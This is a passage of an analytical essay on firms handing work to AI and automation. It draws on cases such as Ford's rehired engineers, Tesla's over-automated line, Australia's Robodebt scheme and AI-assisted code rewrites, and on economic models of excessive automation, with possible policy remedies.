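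Ford also kept its machines, but in June 2026 its executives said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with quality problems that had cost it billions. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected to get good products by feeding its design requirements to AI, as SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports. Some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could build their knowledge into the tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

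Ford "hired or promoted" 350 engineers, according to the Associated Press (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants them back*). Some had worked at Ford before and others came from its suppliers. Ford did not say that it had dismissed them because of AI and then called them back. It could fill the posts partly because its suppliers had kept employing such engineers.

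The engineers run mandatory weekly design reviews, look for likely failures before a part reaches a factory, teach younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Machines still do the inspections on the assembly line. According to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ford uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose and electrical connections, and the system alerts an operator, who fixes the fault before the part moves on. Weak designs are harder to catch this way because they may look fine until the car has been on the road for years.

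Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a year in JD Power's survey of new-car quality. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it misses faults that appear later. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America, and Motor1 (2026) reported that it was on course for fewer recalls in 2026 but possibly more recalled vehicles. The company also improved its AI tools and changed its working culture over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the engineers. Ford hardly needs to know this to justify employing them, because at an assumed $200,000 each they would cost $70 million a year, about 1.5% of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing by mid-2024.

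### Automating the wrong task

Tesla's reversal was faster, because the failure was obvious. The company had planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 on an unusually automated line, but in the last week of March 2018 it built about 2,000. In April its chief executive, Elon Musk, told CBS that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it had not worked. He also wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "Humans are underrated." Tesla gave some of the work to people and set up another assembly line with far fewer robots in a tent outside the factory. In the last week of June, Tesla built 5,000 cars, about a fifth of them in the tent. It was fixing many other things at the time, so the results are not a clean test of people against robots.

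On a call with investors that May, Musk described a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It kept failing because machines were bad at picking up fluff. Tesla then compared cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise and stopped fitting them. Someone using Price and Pulliam's matrix would have kept the task and given it to people, who could place the mats.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, did far more harm, with software much simpler than today's AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it for ten months, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. For years before Robodebt, the welfare department had compared the income that recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. Each year, officers picked the roughly 20,000 mismatches most likely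 to involve large overpayments. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details.

Under Robodebt, software sent recipients letters requiring them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the reported pay evenly over the fortnights of the period, which was often a whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

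Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the other half. Averaging the year's earnings gives an income of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. Under an invented rule that cuts benefit by half of any income above A$300, the student appears to have received A$100 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The software would bill the student A$1,300 plus a 10% penalty, although the student owed nothing.

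Even when the software did this sum correctly, the result could be wrong, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change.

The department ran pilots in 2015 but never properly evaluated them. Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact, so most debts would probably be based on averaging. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

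Much of the work that officers had done moved to the recipients, who had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. To save money, the department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. It eventually had to hire many temporary staff to deal with the enquiries.

By early 2017 newspapers were widely reporting debts that were plainly wrong, yet the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four in five of the 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because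 the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Letting people appeal to a human therefore protects only those who appeal, unless the office must also change a rule when appeals against it repeatedly succeed.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and make the rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle.

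### Handovers that lasted

The study of accountants mentioned at the start has better measurements than any of the reversals. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT analysed transactions from 79 small and midsize firms and surveyed 277 accountants, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. They found that 8.5% of the accountants' time, about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, moved away from data entry. Accountants who used the software finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed and increased their weekly client support by 55%.

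These figures don't measure whether the accounts were correct. A firm can close a detailed ledger early with payments in the wrong categories, and the accountants tended to follow the software even when its suggestions were uncertain. Stanford GSB adds that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept its output and gained less from it. This fits the evidence on automation bias and on people who never learn a skill.

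The firms had also chosen to use AI, and firms that adopt new software early may be better run to begin with. Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Human + AI in Accounting*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, and plan to test about 300 accountants with and without AI. The transaction data came through a company that makes the software.

Programmers went much further in 2026. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust", published in July, Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to "The Codebase Rewrite is Back", a November article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the work with a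 team in support. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

No single supervisor could have checked this much work by reading it. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for a careful reader, Bun's code alone would take 33 working weeks. A rewrite can be checked without reading it all, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and have a computer find the differences. Repeating this after every change takes almost no effort, so AI can carry out many steps in a row without a person intervening between them.

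Most office work has no old version to compare with, so these two cases are weak evidence of how AI would do on a legal opinion or a new product. Both accounts also come from people close to the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since late 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The number of faults users find in the new programs over a year or two would be better evidence than the speed of the rewrite.

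### More supervising, less doing

Most companies have not made changes as drastic as Klarna's or as quick as Bun's. A group at MIT spent three years studying how firms use generative AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty firms, and the main paper focuses on just over twenty in health care, retail, finance, insurance, property and manufacturing.

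Firms mostly used AI on three problems. Some had skilled people busy with a growing number of simple tasks, and used AI to speed those up. Others had work that required advice from several specialists, and used AI to predict what the specialists would say. Others used AI to help beginners perform like more experienced workers. An insurer might do all three, with software that fills in forms, answers questions a lawyer used to answer, and guides a new handler through a first flood claim.

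In all of these uses, professional and technical workers did less of the work themselves and spent more time overseeing it. *Humans in the Loop* points out that such jobs vary widely. People generally see running a nuclear plant as interesting and well paid, while factories often struggle to find people to mind automated machines for lower wages. Some of the new office jobs involve the tedious reading of AI-written text, while others involve diagnosing what went wrong. Firms with similar tools made different choices, so managers can influence which kind of job results.

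Some firms met resistance when they used AI on tasks workers enjoyed, which fits what workers told Shao and colleagues about the tasks they want to keep. Armstrong and Shah also recommend occasionally planting errors and rewarding workers who catch them, much as Yin and colleagues do.

The MIT work describes well what companies are trying, but it doesn't establish that any of it worked. The researchers did not measure output or error rates before and after the changes, and they studied companies that were willing to let them in. A firm in the middle of a failed project might have refused.

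### How often do companies rehire?

In 2026 journalists began writing about the "AI boomerang", in which a company cuts jobs because of AI and then hires people to do the same work. Bussewitz writes, in the Associated Press article that mentions Ford, that it "is hard to know" how common this is. Three organisations are often the sources for such stories, and each sells something to employers.

| Organisation | What it sells | What it has offered as evidence |
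|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Recruitment and temporary staff | Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care said they had hired people for the same or similar work as jobs cut because of AI |
| SHL | Employment tests | An executive's view that rehiring is now happening |
| Forrester | Research and advice | Analysts' opinions, and a prediction in late 2025 that firms would quietly refill half of the jobs they had cut because of AI |

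Of the three, only Robert Half's comes from a survey of employers, and such surveys can easily mislead. Suppose 300 managers each cut ten jobs because of AI, and half of them later refill one. A journalist could truthfully report that half of these managers had rehired, though only 150 of the 3,000 jobs, or 5%, came back. The count also depends on what "similar work" means. A new employee who checks a chatbot's answers may replace the agent who used to write them, but the job has changed. Even a perfect count of refilled jobs would not show that AI had failed, since a firm may hire again because its business has grown.

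Forrester's prediction may turn out to be right, but it isn't a measurement. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits if employers believe they cut too many jobs. Its survey may still be accurate, but an independent count of jobs cut and refilled would be much stronger evidence.

The news is a poor guide too. Reporters are more likely to cover a famous company that admits a mistake than an insurer whose software has entered claims correctly for two years. But SHL's Lucy Beaumont told the Associated Press that companies also hide their reversals, because shareholders liked the original cuts. The successes that are reported often come from firms that sell AI. The first bias makes failure look more common and the other two make success look more common, and there is no way to tell from press reports which effect is larger.

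### What separates the two groups

| Case | Evidence before the full handover | People with expert knowledge | Could someone spot a bad result cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Averages that could hide the hard cases | Contractors kept answering some questions | Only by looking at each kind of question |
| Ford | Not published | Some left too early | Yes on the assembly line, no in design |
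| Tesla | Too little for so much automation | Still in the factory | Yes, output fell short every week |
| Robodebt | Pilots that nobody properly evaluated | Officers taken out of most cases | Only recipients with old payslips |
| Accountants | Not published | Accountants still in charge | Partly, because the software flags uncertain entries |
| Code rewrites | The old program to compare with | Engineers who knew the program | Yes, automatically |

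Where the move to machines went well, experts stayed close to the work and had some way to tell when the machine was wrong. Where organisations gave work back to people, they had usually lost that expert involvement or the means of spotting errors, or had not tested the machine on the cases that mattered. The Utah prescribing pilot and the Swedish screening trial resemble the successful moves so far, since both gathered evidence on their own patients before going further.

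This pattern comes from six cases, most of them famous for their outcome, and the explanations come largely from the people involved. Pressure might explain it almost as well. Tesla was chasing a weekly target, the Australian government had already put Robodebt's savings in its budget, and Klarna's chief executive blamed the weight given to cost. A manager in a hurry is likely to skip the tests and let the experts go, so the missing tests may be partly a symptom of that pressure. The type of work matters as well. Software engineers can test a rewrite thoroughly, but even a well-intentioned welfare department would have had trouble finding out what someone earned in a particular fortnight five years ago.

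Tesla is a partial exception, because its handover failed even though its managers had experts in the building and could count the cars. But they changed course within months, while Klarna took more than a year to say publicly that quality had suffered, and Robodebt ran for three years after its national launch. Being able to see bad results probably helps organisations reverse a mistaken handover sooner, though it may not prevent one.

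## Whether competing firms automate too much

Tesla bore the cost of its own mistake, whereas the cost of Robodebt's mistakes fell mostly on benefit recipients. A firm that automates may likewise push part of the cost onto people who have no say in the decision, which economists call an externality. If this cost is large, firms can automate too much overall even when each makes the best choice for itself.

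### The case for leaving the choice to firms

A firm knows its own tasks better than any official does, and it loses money when it makes the wrong choice between people and machines. If automation lowers costs, competitors cut their prices to win customers, so buyers get much of the gain. They spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. A regulator who overrides these choices will probably block many useful changes along with the harmful ones.

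David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, makes this case forcefully, calling the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" that rests on an old logical error (Fortune, 2026). History mostly supports him, since earlier waves of automation did not leave most people without work. But the argument leaves out costs that firms impose on others, and four recent models each describe one.

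### Customers who have lost their pay

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this difference in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

Suppose a job costs $50,000 a year and AI can do it for $15,000, which saves $35,000. Replaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each replaced job then costs the industry $17,500 in sales. Fitting AI into the work costs almost nothing for the first job and rises steadily to $50,000 for the last. These are proportions that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in their own illustrations, scaled to a $50,000 wage. With N firms, each one automates until the next job no longer pays:

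share automated = (35,000 − 17,500/N) / 50,000

| Firms in the industry | Sales a firm loses by replacing one worker | Share of jobs automated | Rise in yearly profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,500 | 35% | $3,060 |
| 2 | $8,750 | 52.5% | $2,300 |
| 3 | $5,830 | 58.3% | $1,700 |
| 5 | $3,500 | 63% | $1,100 |
| 10 | $1,750 | 66.5% | $580 |

A single firm would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales. Ten firms automate nearly twice as much and lose about four-fifths of the extra profit. Workers also lose, since their average income per original job is $26,725 with ten firms and $37,750 with one. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so foreseeing the problem doesn't prevent it, and any firm that promised to automate less would gain by breaking the promise.

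AI that saves less can do more damage. If it cost $35,000 a job, the ten firms would be best off not using it, but they would still automate 26.5% of jobs, and each would earn about $2,400 less per original job than before AI arrived. AI that produces more than a person also widens the gap, because each firm automates further to try to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out.

The model's result depends on replaced workers spending less because they earn less. If they soon earned as much as before, there would be no lost sales, and ten firms would be right to automate 70% of jobs. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model also assumes that workers spend half of their income in one industry, which is far too high for an industry like insurance. That share makes sense only if "industry" means most of what households buy, but then there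 are thousands of firms and each bears almost none of the lost sales.

A deeper objection is that falling interest rates could restore the lost demand. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In a textbook economy, the extra saving lowers interest rates until someone else borrows the money and spends it, so total demand recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that there would then be no case for a tax, but reply that the adjustment fails when interest rates are already near zero or when displaced workers can't borrow. US rates have been well above zero since late 2022, so the first condition doesn't currently hold, though a deep recession could bring it back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability and don't claim that a crisis is under way. Falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors,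 would be a sign of one.

### Workers who can't borrow through the change

In *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023), the problem is timing, and it would arise even with a single firm. Suppose a firm can spend $100 on automation now and gain $110 next year. If its owners can borrow and lend at 5%, this is a good investment. A worker the machine displaces loses income now and expects to recover some of it after finding or training for another job. She would like to borrow until then, but few lenders will lend against a job she hasn't found yet. If she can borrow only at 25%, next year's $110 is worth $88 to her today, less than the $100 the firm spent.

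Automating more slowly leaves more to consume in the early years, when displaced workers need it most. Beraja and Zorzi show that taxing automation can therefore raise efficiency when the government can't give displaced workers enough money, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

In a larger version of the model, matched to the US economy and to how wages in different occupations have moved since 1980, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Automation then takes 22 years to get halfway, compared with 15 without the tax. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is small, at 0.20%.

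The model may fit AI less well than it fits factory robots. A firm that subscribes to a language model spends little upfront, so delaying the subscription frees little for consumption. Building the data centres that run language models requires a large early investment, but the firms that decide which tasks to automate don't make it.

### Learning that no single firm pays for

A firm has some reason to keep its employees skilled, but they can take their skills to a competitor. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models what this means for a whole economy. In the model, people begin as workers, learn faster when more tasks are left to people, and eventually become managers. Managers use the same AI that automates tasks to create new ones, which beginners also learn from. Cheaper AI therefore removes some of the work that beginners learn from,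 but it also helps managers create more of it.

If people learn a lot from their work, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate a limited share of tasks, people learn quickly, and cheaper AI makes them learn faster still. In the other, firms automate much more, people learn little, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Firms earn about the same profit in both, so they have little reason to prefer either, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from high automation over their careers. Beginners' wages are higher in the high-automation state, so a government that tracks only pay could miss the harm.

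In older theories of training, a trainee can solve this problem by accepting a lower wage to pay for her own training. Afrouzi and colleagues reply that one trainee's pay cut won't change what a firm automates, and that how fast she learns depends on the combined choices of all firms.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people learn only by doing the tasks. The experiments with programmers and schoolchildren support part of it, since people who let AI do the thinking learned less. But a law firm could also give beginners old cases to work through, as flight schools use simulators. If such practice works nearly as well, automation does much less harm. And if people learn little from routine work, the model has only one outcome and no trap.

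### Thinner data for AI to learn from

AI systems learn partly from records of what people do. When people pass on an AI's answer instead of handling a case unaided, they add little new information to those records, which makes the next system worse for everyone who uses it. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) combines this effect with the loss of skill that comes from delegating. In its model, workers rather than firms choose how much to use AI, but a firm that chose for them would ignore the same harm to future users.

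If all newcomers start with little skill, workers in Cai's simulation give AI 88% of the work. A planner who took the data into account would cut this to 39%. This would raise lifetime welfare by the equivalent of 11.8% in the long run, but by only 0.3% after counting the years of lower output during the transition. If newcomers start with varied skills, the long-run gain is 7.2%, or 1.5% after counting the transition. Even an AI that used data twenty times as efficiently would not solve the problem, because the records would contain little new to extract.

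Cai's argument depends on AI needing fresh human examples to improve. Cai acknowledges that it often doesn't when a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics or a code rewrite that can be compared with the old program. The argument is stronger for work such as refusing an insurance claim, where a mistake may never be discovered. AI developers do pay experts to write and grade examples, which weakens the argument by putting a price on some of the information that Cai's workers give away free. In support of the argument, Cai cites a finding that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT appeared.

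### Research and taxes that favour replacing people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo warned in 2020 of "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. They argued that researchers and investors put too much effort into machines that imitate what people already do, and too little into tools that would give people new tasks.

Taxes also encourage firms to automate too much. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, and equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax reform of 2017. Suppose a task takes $100 of a person's time or $110 of machinery. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the person costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm picks the machine even though it uses $10 more in resources.

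Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb responded to the call for a change of direction in a 2023 article in *Science*. They argued that a tool which automates one person's expertise can open the work to many others, as satellite navigation did for driving. Officials deciding which research to support may not be able to tell in advance which effect a tool will have. Others defend low taxes on equipment because investment tends to raise wages in general. Neither reply justifies taxing labor and equipment so differently, and the case against that difference needs fewer assumptions about the future of AI than any other argument for restraint. The claim that research favors automation too much is harder to prove, since nobody can observe the tools that developers didn't build.

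### Fewer beginners

Economists have studied young workers most closely. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month using records from ADP, a payroll company. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

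Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this as a description and not as proof that AI is the cause. The rival explanations vary in strength.

| Rival explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | They could depress hiring more in some occupations than others | The gap kept widening long after rates peaked |
| Remote work | Jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home | The gap remains after allowing for remote work |
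| Education | The gap shrinks after allowing for education | AI may affect educated beginners most, because it has learned what textbooks teach |
| Earlier trends | The occupations had already diverged somewhat, especially around the pandemic | By late 2022 the exposed ones were back at their old relative position, and they have since fallen below it |
| An unusual sample | The gap is smaller in national surveys | Government records show a similar pattern |

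Other studies have mixed results. According to a brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, though total employment was no different at firms that use AI heavily than elsewhere. According to Catrinescu, US advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%.

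However, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that within occupations highly exposed to AI, ads for junior and senior jobs have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) cite work on 110 economies with a similar result, and a German study that attributes the decline mainly to the recession.

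Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment that asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points higher on a five-point scale when the extra work was standardised than when it needed judgement. They expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, but beginners more. These are questionnaire answers, but they suggest that firms will first automate the simple work that beginners have usually learned from.

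Fewer junior hires would fit Afrouzi and colleagues' concern about lost learning, but firms automating the right amount might also hire fewer juniors. A shortage of experienced people, with their pay rising sharply, would be better evidence, though it could take a decade to appear. The data fit the other models less well. Without widespread job losses, too little pay has disappeared to damage demand. Beraja and Zorzi model workers who lose a job, whereas most of the people behind the 19% gap never got one.

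Layoffs that companies attribute to AI add little to the evidence. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than one million US job cuts announced in 2025, according to a count cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Even that figure may be too high, because firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons, as the French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

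### How large the gains are

The size of the productivity gain matters because so-so automation displaces people and gives little in return. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms last spring. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31% of the users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains within three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they didn't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, buyers won't share in the gains for some time, which weakens the case for letting firms choose how much to automate. But competition may force prices down sooner than managers expect.

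More encouragingly, a euro-area survey reported by Banque de France (2026) found that in manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This may be because firms that are already growing invest more in everything, including AI. In 2025 Acemoglu put the likely gain in US productivity from AI at no more than about 0.7% over ten years. That estimate is probably much too low, because it counted only tasks within reach of the AI of about 2023, and the systems of late 2026 can do far more.

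### What governments could do

| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost if that problem is small |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automated tasks | Lost demand, and displaced workers who can't borrow | Firms keep people on work that machines do more cheaply |
| Training subsidy | Lost learning, and partly thinner data | The public pays for training that firms would have done anyway |
| Works councils | Part of the lost demand, through severance pay | Slower decisions, and agreements that favour current staff over applicants |
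| Slower adoption | Displaced workers who can't borrow, and thinner data | Buyers and other workers wait longer for the gains |

In the example with ten firms, each firm ignores $15,750 of the $17,500 in sales that replacing a worker destroys. A yearly tax of $15,750 on each automated job would bring the firms back to automating 35% of jobs and, if the government returned the money to them in equal shares, raise yearly profit by about $2,480 per original job. If replaced workers found equally good jobs at once, the same tax would cost the firms $2,480 per original job, because they would automate 38.5% of jobs when 70% was best. A tax half as large would give three-quarters of the gain in the first case and a quarter of the loss in the second. Counting profits alone, the half-sized tax has an expected gain if the chance of the first case is above 25%, while the full tax needs a chance above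 50%.

A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because it takes the same share of profits whatever they do. A universal basic income would not change it either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see both as ways to share the gains if AI eventually does nearly all the work.

An automation tax is harder to collect than to calculate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but most of the change seems to come from firms not hiring juniors, which leaves no replaced job for an inspector to find. A tax in one country could also push the work abroad. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a tax on AI in general could backfire by discouraging managers from creating new tasks. They would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new ones at the same rate. But the two uses may be hard to separate, because one AI subscription can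 serve both purposes.

A training subsidy is the most direct answer to lost learning, and its cost per extra trainee depends on how many trainees firms would have taken anyway. If a government pays $5,000 for each of 1,000 trainees and firms would have hired 800 of them without it, each extra trainee costs $25,000. That may still be worth paying if the loss of learning is severe. The subsidy should require trainees to do some of the work unaided, because they will learn too little if they only watch a machine.

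Works councils, which employees elect to deal with management, are common in Germany and several other European countries. Since 2021, German councils have had the right to call in an expert when an employer introduces AI. In the ten-firm example, a council that won $10,000 in severance for each replaced worker would cut the automated share from 66.5% to 47.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that such a deal can't correct the whole problem, because most of the lost sales fall on rival firms outside the talks. A council could also protect time for practice, though the employees who elect it already have jobs and may care less about beginners. There is some evidence against the fear that worker representation scares off investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in 2021 that German firms with workers' representatives on their boards invested at least as much as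 similar firms without them.

Governments have tried to slow automation in small ways. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation and that Nevada taxed self-driving vehicles. If displaced workers can borrow, or AI can improve without fresh human examples, slowing adoption mostly postpones its benefits. Paying displaced workers directly would avoid the delay, but Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the help their tax provides would take about $20,000 for each worker in an automated occupation, far more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.
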